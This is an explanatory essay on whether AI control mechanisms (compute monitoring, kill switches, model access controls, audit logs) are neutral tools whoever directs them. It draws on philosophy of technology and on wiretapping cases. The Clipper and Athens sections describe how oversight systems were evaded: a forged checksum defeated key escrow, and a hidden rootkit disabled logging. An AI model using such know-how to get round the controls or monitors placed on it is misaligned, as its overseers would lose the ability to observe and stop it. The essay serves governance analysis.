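# Are AI control mechanisms neutral tools, whoever directs them?

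## What AI control mechanisms are and who can direct them

A cloud company notices that one customer has kept tens of thousands of AI chips busy for weeks, so the customer is very probably training a large AI model. The company can report the training run to the authorities, stop it, or ignore it. What changes if a ministry or an international body tells the company which to do?

The company's records and its power to close accounts are AI control mechanisms, which are technical or administrative means of observing, limiting or stopping the building or use of AI. On one view, these mechanisms are neutral. Whoever is in charge can use the same records and the same power to close accounts, and praise or blame belongs to that person or body. On the rival view, the mechanisms are not neutral, because their design favours some ends, or some people in charge, over others. Assessing either view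 requires knowing what the mechanisms do and who might direct them.

### Compute, training and weights

*Compute* is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to build and run AI models. Developers build a model by *training* it. A program shows the model enormous numbers of examples and adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it whenever it gets something wrong. Those strengths are numbers called *weights*, and once training ends they are in effect the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reports that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Inference* is running the finished model, which happens each time someone asks it a question.

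Most people use a leading model through servers that its developer owns or rents, and the weights stay on those servers. The developer can refuse a request, close an account, or fix a fault for every user at once. Other developers publish their weights. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor or stop its use. Websites that host the files can take them down, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies people have already made.

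### Four kinds of mechanism

*Compute monitoring* means tracking who is using large amounts of compute, how much they are using, and roughly what for. Cloud companies already collect most of this information for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a provider can probably distinguish a large training run from other work, and estimate how much computation it has used, without looking at the customer's code or data. The provider would have to look at them to learn what the customer is training the model on or whether the customer has tested it for dangers. Other monitoring proposals rely on a building's electricity use, registers of who owns which chips, or counters built into the chips.

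A *kill switch* stops AI work that is already under way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the crudest version, which is to cut a data centre's main and backup power or unplug particular chips. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on AI models in use, lists gentler steps for a model that runs on a company's servers: slowing a customer's access, suspending the customer, retiring a version of the model and, in a catastrophe, closing the whole platform. Engineers have also proposed chips that need an *expiring licence*, a permission that lapses unless an authority renews it, after which the chip slows drastically or stops. These chips still need years of research. All of these methods work best while the AI stays in a few known buildings. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively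 straightforward in data centres and much more difficult once a system has spread to personal computers.

*Model access controls* determine who may use a model and how much. The developer or cloud company identifies its customers, sets terms, and can grant or withdraw access for a whole organisation, one project within it, or a single digital key. Some of these controls are purely commercial in origin. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI sorted its business customers into six tiers with rising usage limits, and a customer reached the top tier after paying $1,000. A company can use the same controls to enforce a safety rule or a sanctions list. The controls do not restrict anyone who has the model's weights.

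An *audit log* lets someone find out afterwards what a system did. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists typical entries for an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer: which agent acted, which human authorised it, what data it touched, what operation it performed, whether the rules allowed it, and when. A *tamper-evident* log shows any later changes, deletions or gaps. Designers have to decide both who keeps the log and who can read it, because these are separate powers. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes the question of who may read, query or export the entries. The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logs, kept for at least six months, from systems it classes as high-risk, but these duties do not apply yet.

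### Principal, operator and subject

The *principal* is the person or body whose instructions a control mechanism carries out. The *operator* runs the mechanism from day to day. The *subject* is whoever the operator watches, limits or stops. If a ministry tells a cloud company to report an AI developer's large training runs, the ministry is the principal, the company is the operator, and the developer is the subject. If the company closes the developer's account for breaking the company's terms of service, the company is both principal and operator.

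These are roles, and one organisation can hold several. The developer whose training run the cloud company is watching is also the principal over its own users' access. Several leading AI developers also own their data centres or work very closely with the firm that does, so operator and subject can be the same company, which then reports on itself. Heim and colleagues therefore want any rules to cover such internal use. *Right to History* (2026) points out that the AI Act's logging rule tacitly assumes a central provider who controls the log, whereas a person who runs an AI agent on a home computer is provider, deployer and overseer at once.

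AI control mechanisms depend heavily on the operator. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for controlling AI models in use against opponents of different strengths and positions. Against an unskilled user, thirteen were adequate. Against a state that runs the service itself and does not want to comply, seventeen were inadequate and three gave partial protection. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement (a second rater checked a related set of scores, and only for seven mechanisms), but the pattern is what one would expect. Most of these mechanisms consist of an operator following procedures and reporting honestly, so they largely stop working for a distant principal if the operator stops cooperating.

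### Companies, states and multistakeholder bodies

Proposals for controlling AI usually put a company, a state or a *multistakeholder body* in charge. A multistakeholder body is an institution in which governments, companies, experts or civil groups share decisions and none decides alone. No such body directs a kill switch for AI chips today, so much of what follows about these bodies relies on analogy.

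Companies, states and shared bodies have different aims, though the differences are not clear-cut. A company wants revenue, a good reputation and freedom from lawsuits, and it may also have convictions about safety that go beyond what the law requires. A state may want to protect the public, guard military secrets and keep its industry ahead of a rival's, and an official may pursue all three with one order. A shared body can pursue only what its members agree on, and some members have more influence than others. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) relays an argument by Raji and Okolo that dominant states and corporations shape the priorities of international AI governance while most countries have little say in the agenda.

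Companies, states and international bodies differ most in their legal power. A company has its contracts and physical possession of its machines, so it can refuse only its own customers. A state can compel everyone inside its borders, including unwilling companies, but its power abroad is limited. An international body has the powers that its members have granted. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the agency works by the consent of the states that signed up and cannot switch off a nuclear facility remotely.

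These powers also determine which mechanisms a principal can get. Ansari's survey of hardware controls finds that companies acting voluntarily can do only what one firm can do alone, such as keeping usage records and closing accounts. A national regulator can build on the same records and add legal duties to identify customers and to report. A treaty body would need much more because its members do not trust one another, including compute meters inside the chips, proof of what a training run involved, and hardware off-switches. A company or a national regulator could start this year with what is already installed, but a treaty body could not, because most of what it needs, apart from physical inspection, does not exist in working form.

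Principals differ in who can hold them to account. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) draws the standard contrast, in which constitutional limits restrain states and fiduciary duties restrain companies. But directors owe those duties mainly to the company and its owners, so a customer who unfairly loses access has little recourse beyond the contract. A citizen can sue the state or vote against the government, but a foreigner it cuts off has no vote and often no practical way to sue. In a shared body, each member answers to its own parliament or board, and it may be hard to hold anyone accountable for the joint decision.

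*The Law of Stop* (2026) shows that laws and standards differ on who has the authority to halt an AI system. Some name a state authority, in one case alongside the developer and provider. Others leave the decision to the organisation that runs the system and name no outside authority.

Someone subject to a company's control who dislikes its decisions can go to a competitor or download an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so many users would lose little by switching. A frontier developer would find it much harder to leave its compute provider, since few firms can rent out enough chips. To leave a state's reach, it would have to rent compute abroad or move its business there. Heim and colleagues think this is likely enough that they make their own scheme's success depend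 on many countries adopting it. An agreement among most of the chip-owning states would leave a developer almost nowhere to go. The less one trusts the body in charge, the more this looks like a danger of the agreement rather than its purpose.

A company can act fastest, because it can suspend an account as soon as someone with the authority decides to. A state can be nearly as fast when it acts by direct order. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists an American export-control directive on two AI models that took effect on 12 June 2026 and ended on 30 June. General rules take the same state far longer. In October 2023 a presidential order called for American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs, but in 2024 the customer-identification rule was still only a proposal. Shared bodies are slower again, and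 may take years or decades to set up. Unlike a single company or state, they may also have to wait for a party that does not respond. Some designs would let a training run start only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, and Ansari lists how to handle a party's failure to respond among the open questions.

### How a mechanism comes under a new principal

An AI control mechanism can stay in use after the person or body it was built for is no longer in charge. That change can happen in four ways, which differ in who notices and who has a chance to object.

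*Transfer* is a change of owner, through a sale, a bankruptcy or new investors taking control. If a cloud company fails and a competitor buys its data centres, the buyer may also acquire the customer records and the power to close accounts. The same staff may continue to operate the mechanism.

In a *succession*, a new person takes over the same office, as after an election or the appointment of a new chief executive. The American reporting plan for cloud companies ended this way when a new administration revoked the order behind it in January 2025. This removed the instruction to pass on some of the information in the companies' billing records. The companies still had the records, which they had never kept for the government's sake.

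In *commandeering*, the owner keeps the mechanism, but a principal with legal or coercive power makes the operator use it for that principal's ends, whether or not the operator agrees. For example, the AI developer Anthropic disabled the two models for all its customers because of the US government's directive of June 2026, even though it disputed the government's reasons (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

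*Intrusion* means that an outsider takes over the mechanism without any right to it, for instance by stealing an administrator's password and then reading the logs or shutting out customers. The rightful principal may not find out for months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, and cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Stealing a model's weights is a different offence, because the thief gets a copy of the model that the developer cannot monitor or switch off, but gains no power over the developer's other users. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

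## What it means to call a control mechanism neutral

Someone who calls a control mechanism neutral may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic switched off two models because the US government ordered it to, presumably by the same means it would have used if the decision had been its own. One could conclude that the off switch is neutral because it works for whoever is in charge, but that may support only one of the three claims.

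*Same function* means the mechanism performs the same operation for anyone who commands it. Software for closing accounts closes them for a fraud investigator and a censor alike. This is true of most control mechanisms, and it doesn't establish much.

*No built-in favour* means that the design does not make some ends, or some principals, easier to serve than others. Suppose a cloud company has a switch that can cut off whole countries but not single customers. The switch works the same way for whoever uses it, but it is far more useful to a government that wants to punish a rival country than to a company that wants to stop one fraudster.

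*Same results* means that the outcome is the same whoever is in charge, which is nearly always false. When a company closes a developer's account, the developer may open another elsewhere, but a state can order every cloud company in the country to close that developer's accounts.

Such differences are what the *tool thesis* predicts. It holds that a mechanism has no leaning of its own, so praise or blame for its effects belongs to its principal. If one person builds a cabinet with a hammer and another bends a nail, nobody concludes that the hammer was biased. Identical results under very different principals would count more against the thesis, because they would suggest that the mechanism was producing them. The disagreement is about whether mechanisms have a built-in leaning.

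### The case for the tool thesis

The tool thesis is popular outside philosophy. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, cites a remark attributed to Noam Chomsky that technology is like a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull equally well. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, and few have defended it at length. The main exception is Joseph Pitt, whose 2014 argument is still discussed. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), for example, in *The Ethics of Technology*, assess a debate between Pitt and David Morrow.

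Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, of a kind that motivates action. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the rest of the argument:

1. If made objects contain values in any sense worth discussing, people must be able to find those values by examining the objects.
2. People cannot find values by examining objects.
3. So made objects contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

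Pitt asks the reader to find the value in a bridge's blueprint. The blueprint gives numbers for the height of the arch and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing marks either as a moral choice. People also see different things in the same object. A university president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees a step towards a professional career, so it is unclear whose values the stadium would contain. The tool thesis adds that praise and blame belong where the values are, which is with people.

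Miller replies that a value can be present without anyone noticing it. Bars that divide a city bench into separate seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, and most passers-by may never wonder why the bars exist. Heyndels is not persuaded by Miller's objections and attacks the claim that people cannot find values by examining objects. Pitt looks at a bridge and finds only bricks, stone and pavement, but a purely physical description also leaves out that it is a bridge. Calling it a bridge means saying what somebody made it to do. Biologists and social scientists establish functions from evidence, and once people know what a thing is for, they can ask whom that purpose helps or harms.

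Miller also offers a test, by which an object embodies a value if it needs certain features to perform a value-laden function well and those features have no other reasonable justification. Suppose a cloud company's sign-up form has a compulsory field for the customer's religion, which feeds into the software that suspends accounts. The company doesn't need the field for billing or security. The field would meet Miller's test, and we could tell this without knowing what the designer intended. A field for nationality is a harder case, because the company may need it to comply with sanctions.

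Heyndels reads Pitt as claiming that artefacts (made objects) *cannot* embody moral values, so a single convincing counterexample, even an imaginary one, would refute the claim. It would not show that every artefact embodies moral values, and some control mechanisms could do so while others do not.

For control mechanisms, the argument about whether tools contain values matters less than it seems to. Pitt could accept that a switch for cutting off whole countries suits some ends better than others and still deny that the switch contains a value. A claim of built-in favour is about what a design makes easy, which an engineer can check without deciding where values reside.

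The political scientist Taylor Boas came to the tool thesis by studying governments. In the 1990s many politicians and commentators expected the internet to bring down authoritarian rule. Kalathil and Boas (2003), in *Open Networks, Closed Regimes*, tested this expectation on eight countries. They start from the observation that the internet is only a set of connections between computers and has no effect apart from human use. They found that people used it for opposing ends. In Egypt the banned Muslim Brotherhood put up a campaign site before the 2000 elections, while the government put its own services online. Saudi Arabia delayed public access for several years until it had perfected its means of blocking content. Cuba steered most citizens towards a national network that carried government-authorised material.

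In *Weaving the Authoritarian Web*, Boas (2004) concludes from China and Saudi Arabia that the internet is a tool whose political effects depend largely on who controls it and how they want to use it. Fernandez, a teacher who has assigned the article alongside critics of this view, identifies its core as the passage where Boas writes that the internet has "no inherent political logic". Its designers included features that made it hard to control, but nothing in the architecture ensured that it would remain so as it spread.

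This is good evidence that the internet in general has no fixed political leaning, but much weaker evidence about any particular network. An opposition party that took over Cuba's national network would probably have found it well suited to distributing approved material and badly suited to open debate, at least until somebody rebuilt it. If states can shape a tool to serve them, the resulting tool has a built-in bias. Kalathil and Boas say they are not arguing that the internet is merely a tool of repressive governments.

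### Designs that settle a dispute

The political theorist Langdon Winner makes the best-known case against the tool thesis in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986, first published in 1980). He argues that people can settle a dispute by building something. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, who was fighting a union at his Chicago reaper factory, spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that unskilled workers could run. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was gone.

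Nobody has to intend such an effect. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only for very large growers. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Winner knows of no one who called this a plot. Similarly, if complying with a monitoring scheme cost every cloud company a million dollars a year, the scheme would favor the biggest companies, whatever its designers intended.

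Winner adds that designers have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a system. Once people have spent money on it and formed habits around it, that freedom is practically gone.

Winner's most famous example has the weakest historical evidence. Robert Moses, who built roads and parks around New York from the 1920s, put about two hundred low bridges over the parkways on Long Island. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses. According to Winner, Moses wanted to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from the public park at Jones Beach.

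Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced this story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and from there to two conversations held decades after Moses began building. Joerges found no earlier source for the motive. American parkways generally excluded buses and trucks anyway, and people could reach the beaches by other roads. Campanella (2017), in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, later compared the original bridges on one of Moses's parkways with bridges on other parkways of the period. Campanella found that clearances on Moses's parkway were substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. But Campanella also holds, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, that the general ban on commercial vehicles had nothing to do with race. So Moses may well have wanted low bridges for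 the reason Caro gives, but the ban already kept buses out.

Winner's argument does not depend on this doubtful example, because it has others. Joerges's theory is a more serious challenge. *Scams Cannot be Busted* (Joerges 1999), a reply to two critics, denies that his case depends on Moses's intentions and doubts that Winner's claim holds for any technical object. Joerges thinks the power of built things lies in authorisation, meaning who owns them, who may use them and who can speak for them. He thinks their physical form rarely matters, and only in trivial ways when it does. Applied to AI, this would mean that an off switch gets its power from the contract or law that entitles somebody to press it.

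The parkways support Joerges up to a point, since it was mainly a rule that kept buses off them. But bridges are harder to undo than rules. A later official could have lifted the bus ban with a signature, but twelve-foot buses would still have faced bridges with nine or eleven feet of clearance at the kerb. Miller gives this durability as the main reason to take values in technology seriously, because what designers build in can go on having effects after they have gone. Durability matters a great deal for a control mechanism because its principal may change overnight.

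Wood (1996), in *The Question of the Neutrality of Technology*, makes another argument, which doesn't depend on disputed history. Wood grants that no artefact produces an effect by itself and that some artefacts serve many purposes, but argues that artefacts are not causally neutral, because people must act in particular ways to use them for any purpose. Those actions can also make people's lives better or worse, whatever their later results. For example, if a company controls access to a model through named accounts, the operator must first identify everyone who wants access, whether the principal wants to keep out terrorists or journalists. Even a principal with modest aims ends up with a list of names, which a later principal may inherit.

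### Systems that need a central authority

Winner also argues that some technologies require a particular kind of authority, while others only suit one. The atom bomb is his clearest example of a requirement. It is so lethal that any government that has one needs a rigid chain of command around it, and a democracy has to try to keep that hierarchy from spreading to the rest of public life. Advocates of solar power claim only that it suits local self-government, not that it requires democracy.

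Plutonium fuel shows how a technical danger can become a reason for political control. If reactors ran on plutonium, thieves might steal some, and governments would have grounds to vet workers, tap telephones and perhaps impose emergency rule to recover it. Winner cites a 1975 legal study that predicted the case for infringing people's rights in these ways would come to seem compelling once the risk of theft was real.

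Wood rejects the general claim that specific artefacts require specific social relations in the organisations that use them. Studies of workplaces found that people had considerable freedom in how they organised the work around a given machine. Winner similarly concedes that although a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, a ship at the dock needs only a caretaker.

AI control mechanisms fall somewhere in between. An off switch is useless if everyone subject to it can override it, so some person or group has to hold the power to use it and keep others from getting it. Threshold signatures, which are valid only if a set number of key holders take part, could spread that power over several institutions. The plutonium problem remains even then, because if a thief with the right keys could shut down a country's AI services, the government would have a strong case for vetting and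 watching everyone who came near those keys. An audit log needs less central authority, because many people can read a log without being able to change it.

### Who gains more from a shut-off device

Built-in favour is often a matter of degree. According to a commentary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, guns may not kill people by themselves, but they make it much more likely that people will die in a particular way. Similarly, one can ask how much a control mechanism raises different principals' chances of getting what they want.

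Suppose a shut-off device raises a company's chance of enforcing its will on an AI developer from 10% to 40%, and raises a state's chance from 30% to 90%. These figures, and those for the alternative design in the last column, are invented.

| Principal | No device | Shut-off device | Alternative design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| State | 30% | 90% | 70% |

The shut-off device raises the company's chance by 30 percentage points and the state's by 60. In relative terms the company gains more, since its chance quadruples while the state's triples. But the state's lead grows from 20 points to 50, which is what matters if the worry is that the state will become too powerful. Does the state's extra gain come from the device or from the state itself?

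A defender of the tool thesis would attribute the state's higher chance of stopping the developer to the state's own powers. The device stops the developer's machines whether the company or the state directs it. A developer cut off by the company can rent machines from somebody else, but the state can forbid every firm in the country to serve the developer and prosecute anyone who tampers with the device. If the company had those powers, its chance would also rise to 90%. On this view, people who dislike the outcome should limit the state's powers and leave the device alone.

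A critic would attribute the extra gain to the device, because its designers made it work best for a principal who can block every other way out. They could have chosen the alternative design, which adds 40 points for each principal and leaves the state's lead at 20. Perhaps that design relies on evidence that any principal can show to a court, and so depends less on police powers. If it was available, choosing the shut-off device favoured the state, even if nobody intended that.

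The state's other powers and the design both contribute to the 60 points, and there is no general way to divide the credit between them. But we can determine which decisions would change the outcome. If engineers can build the alternative, the choice of design matters, and the tool thesis is misleading because it directs attention only to the principal. If every workable design gives the state the larger gain, the only decisions left are whether to build the device and what limits to put on the state. The critic's case is therefore weak when nobody knows how to build the mechanism differently.

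### Holders and subjects

A control mechanism strengthens whoever holds it against whoever is subject to it, and changing the principal doesn't change this. In the invented example, the developer's chance of getting its own way falls from 90% to 60% against the company and from 70% to 10% against the state. If an international body took over the device, the developer could still lose its machines, though for breaking a treaty rather than a contract or a law.

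Control mechanisms are more like sea dikes than knives, to use a contrast that Miller relays from the philosophers van de Poel and Kroes. A knife cuts, and whether the cutting does good or harm is a separate matter. A sea dike protects people from flooding, a function that is hard to describe without mentioning safety. A control mechanism lets one party observe, limit or stop another, so describing its function means describing an inequality between them. Wood's conclusion that artefacts are not politically neutral when they increase or reduce people's control over their own lives also applies to control mechanisms.

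None of this makes control mechanisms bad. Most people would want somebody to be able to stop a developer that was about to release something catastrophic. A defender of the tool thesis may answer that the point is trivial, since every lock strengthens the person with the key. The point does not help in comparing principals, because it holds for all of them, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to build the mechanism. A sale, an election, a government order or a theft can transfer control of it, and the subjects will be exposed to whoever has control next.

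One objection is that a mechanism can also bind its holder. Suppose a cloud company keeps a tamper-evident log of every account it closes, and a court can read the log. The company then has to be more careful about whom it cuts off. But this example fits the general claim, because the company is the log's subject and the court is its principal, so the log strengthens the court against the company.

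The general claim is harder to apply when there is no second principal. Suppose a company that can already close accounts instantly adds a 48-hour delay to its own software so that customers have time to appeal. The delay gives nobody new power over the customers, and it weakens the company for their benefit. So the general claim holds for mechanisms that observe or stop a subject, but fails for parts whose only effect is to restrain the holder.

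Much then depends on whether the holder can remove the restraint. If the company's engineers can delete the delay in an afternoon, it binds the company only as long as the company wants it to. The delay is more than a promise if customers would notice its removal, or if someone outside the company must consent to removing it. Moses's bridges show that a physical design can also restrain later principals, including those with better intentions. An official who wanted to run buses to the beach would have had to deal with the low bridges first.

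### Four questions about any mechanism

A control mechanism's *granularity* is how finely it can tell one user, place or use from another. A cloud company that spots a large training run from the outside cannot tell whether the model is meant for medicine or for weapons. A principal who relies on that information can only stop both projects or neither. That suits someone who wants less AI of every kind, but not someone who is worried about a single use. Finer granularity is not always safer, because it lets a principal spare the innocent but also lets a hostile one single out a newspaper or an opposition party.

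Control mechanisms differ in what happens when nobody acts. A cloud account normally stays open until someone closes it, whereas a chip with an expiring licence would stop working unless someone renewed the licence. This default determines the outcome when people disagree or are slow to answer, so it matters most for shared bodies, which are the most likely to deadlock. If every member must agree before anything is done, one member who stays silent can keep a developer's account open or shut the developer down by letting its licence expire.

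Some uses of a control mechanism are easier to see than others. A customer finds out quickly that an account has been closed, but may never learn that someone has been reading the records. Miller suggests that an open political decision to keep black New Yorkers off the beaches would probably have met opposition, while low bridges, if Winner's account of them is right, could keep them away without anyone noticing. Hidden use is most valuable to a principal who could not defend it in public. Subjects can't complain about a use they don't know about, and a court or parliament that is equally unaware can hardly restrain it.

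How much a control mechanism constrains people depends partly on whether they can avoid it. The bridges on Long Island did little to constrain people who could take another road to the beach. Small tomato growers couldn't avoid the effects of the harvester so easily, because they had to sell in the same market as the farms that used it. Whether subjects can avoid an AI control mechanism depends on how many suppliers it covers and what the subjects need. A chatbot user can switch suppliers far more easily than a frontier developer can, and if every suitable chip had the same shut-off device, the developer would have no alternative.

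## Wiretapping systems that came under different users

Police were tapping telephones long before anyone tried to control AI, so wiretapping offers the longest record of what happens to a control mechanism over time. Usually, a phone company has equipment that can copy customers' calls, and an investigator with a court order tells the company whose calls to copy. The investigator is the principal, the company is the operator and the customer is the subject. Since 2004, foreign spies, unidentified intruders and clients who wanted to read journalists' messages have also used systems built or sold for this purpose.

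### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the phone company AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls so well that nobody could feasibly listen in. The US government worried that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps. Matt Blaze, then a young cryptographer at AT&T, later recalled what followed (Blaze 2011, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*). The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, hurriedly designed a replacement called the Clipper chip, and AT&T agreed to use it. The government announced the chip in April 1993. It would encrypt calls strongly, but the government would hold a spare key to every chip, an arrangement called *key escrow*.

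Companies could sell encryption freely at home, but to export it they needed a licence under the same laws that covered rocket launchers. The government offered to let them freely export products with key escrow. It also agreed to buy a large number of AT&T's new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

Every chip had its own permanent key. The plan was to split a copy of that key into two halves, each useless alone, and to give the halves to two different escrow agencies. A wiretap would then work as follows:

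1. At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a temporary key. The chip sent a 128-bit block of data containing its serial number, the temporary key locked with its permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum (a short number for detecting errors or tampering). A further key, common to all Clipper chips, encrypted the whole block.
2. Investigators recorded the call and the block, opened the block with the common key, and read the serial number.
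3. They sent the serial number to both agencies, and each agency returned its half of the permanent key.
4. They joined the halves, unlocked the temporary key and decrypted the call.

Because each key was split between two agencies, a corrupt official at one would have needed an accomplice at the other. But the split protected a key only until the agencies released it. Investigators who had a chip's permanent key could then decrypt any call they had recorded from that chip, even one made outside the dates the warrant covered, unless another rule or device prevented it.

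Blaze got a card with a related chip from the NSA and examined how the system prevented people from using the encryption without sending a genuine block. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it received a block that passed its checks. But it did not have the other chip's permanent key, so it could not check whether the locked part of the block held the right temporary key. It could test only the checksum, which had 16 bits and therefore 65,536 possible values. A user could try made-up blocks until one passed, which took roughly that many attempts. The call then went through with strong encryption, and investigators who opened the block would find nothing they could use.

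The government's standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that key escrow had met its basic design objective and that private use was voluntary. That may be true, but Blaze's result meant that skilled criminals could escape wiretaps that still worked on careless users, which made Clipper least useful against the people investigators most wanted to hear.

The flaw did not let outsiders listen in, although people often cite Clipper as a warning about outsiders, as Nvidia does in arguing against kill switches for AI chips (NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*). The danger from outsiders was that they might steal the key database, which would have been a very attractive target. Blaze thinks this problem would have made key escrow fail even without the flaw. So would the cost, because Clipper required special hardware when software could encrypt almost for free. AT&T was the only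 company that made a full product with the chip. Clipper was effectively dead by 1996, and by the end of the decade the government had also given up on its successors and relaxed the export rules.

Since hardly anyone used Clipper, nobody learned whether thieves would have obtained the keys. Investigators seem to have managed without it. Blaze reports that American police and prosecutors carried out 3,194 legal wiretaps in 2010 and met encryption in six of them, but it never kept them from getting the evidence. They usually found a readable copy, or the key, on somebody's computer. These figures are from before popular messaging apps encrypted everything by default, so they are less relevant to the present.

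### The Athens affair

In March 2005 the Greek prime minister learned that somebody was tapping his mobile phone. The intruders were listening to about 100 phones, including those of his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior naval staff, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, reconstructed what happened from parliamentary testimony and technical records.

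All the victims were customers of Vodafone Greece, which ran its network on switches (the computers that connect calls) made by the Swedish company Ericsson. Ericsson's system for lawful wiretaps had two parts. Software inside the switch copied calls and sent the copies to the police, and the phone company's staff entered each court order in a separate management program. Both parts kept a list of taps, so an auditor could find an unauthorised tap by comparing the taps that were running with those that had been ordered.

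Vodafone Greece had not bought the wiretap option, but a routine upgrade in early 2003 put the call-copying software on its switches without the management program. The network could then be used to tap calls, but it lacked the usual means of detecting that someone was doing so. A Greek decree specifying the procedures for lawful interception took effect only in March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive had ordered the intruders' software removed.

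The intruders installed that software on three switches in August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics. It was about 6,500 lines long and altered 29 blocks of the switches' code. It started taps directly through Ericsson's copying software and sent the calls to mobile phones the intruders controlled. It kept the list of bugged numbers in a hidden area of memory and hid itself when technicians listed the running programs. Anyone could switch off the log by typing six spaces after certain harmless commands.

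The intruders exposed their software by accident in January 2005, when they updated it and the update stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson found the software within six weeks. Vodafone removed it at once, which almost certainly warned the intruders, and later lost most of the remaining evidence. An upgrade wiped access logs that nobody had backed up, staff destroyed the visitors' books on the usual schedule, and the switches had kept their transaction logs for only five days to leave space for billing data. The Greek privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in 2007, nobody had identified the intruders or found conclusive evidence that an employee had helped them.

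This intrusion is the best evidence that access built for one user is open to others. Spinellis notes in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that Blaze and the security researcher Steven Bellovin both drew that lesson. The intruders wrote 6,500 lines in an obscure programming language and could perhaps have written their own software for copying calls too, but they would then have had more to write and more to hide.

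Vodafone's network encrypted calls between the handset and the nearest mast, but not inside the network itself, where the intruders intercepted them. Encryption all the way from one caller to the other would have stopped the intruders, but it would also have made lawful wiretaps very difficult. A phone company can hand over the content of calls only if they are readable somewhere in its network.

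Bellovin (2007), in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal*, puts logging and procedure first among the lessons, ahead of the built-in taps. Vodafone's poor record-keeping explains why the intruders were never found, but it explains much less about how they were able to listen. It is relevant there only because the missing management program was also a kind of record-keeping.

### American wiretap law and Salt Typhoon

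U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), usually called CALEA, requires phone companies to build their networks so they can isolate one subscriber's communications and deliver them to the government under a court order or other lawful authorisation. They must do this unobtrusively and without handing over anyone else's calls. They do not have to decrypt messages customers have encrypted themselves. The police may not dictate the design, and companies can build their own wiretap systems, buy them from equipment makers or bring in a third party, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FCC leaders skirt call for wiretap security reform* (2024).

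To guard against government misuse, CALEA also allows a tap inside a company's switching premises to start only with lawful authorisation and the participation of one of the company's own employees. According to the congressional auditor GAO, federal rules add that companies must keep secure and accurate records of all taps, authorised or not. These safeguards should make it hard for police to skip the court, but they do much less against a hacker who has taken over the employee's computer.

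In 2024 it became public that a Chinese hacking group known to investigators as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American telecom companies, including Verizon and AT&T. That November, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers affiliated with China had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. Chinese officials deny the allegations, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

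This was also an intrusion, but the role of the wiretap systems is less clear. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024) that people widely believed CALEA's access requirements had made the attack possible. A senior FBI official was more cautious in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), confirming that the hackers had reached the wiretap systems but saying these were not necessarily the way in at every company.

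What has come out since mostly points to weak security:

- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, found that the hackers had used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses (*Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats*, 2025).
- A report commissioned by CISA had warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks in June 2022. CISA kept it from the public for four years, as Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports.
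- T-Mobile largely avoided a widespread breach because it detected the hackers early. Its security chief and three colleagues physically cut the cable of a compromised machine (SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers*, 2026).
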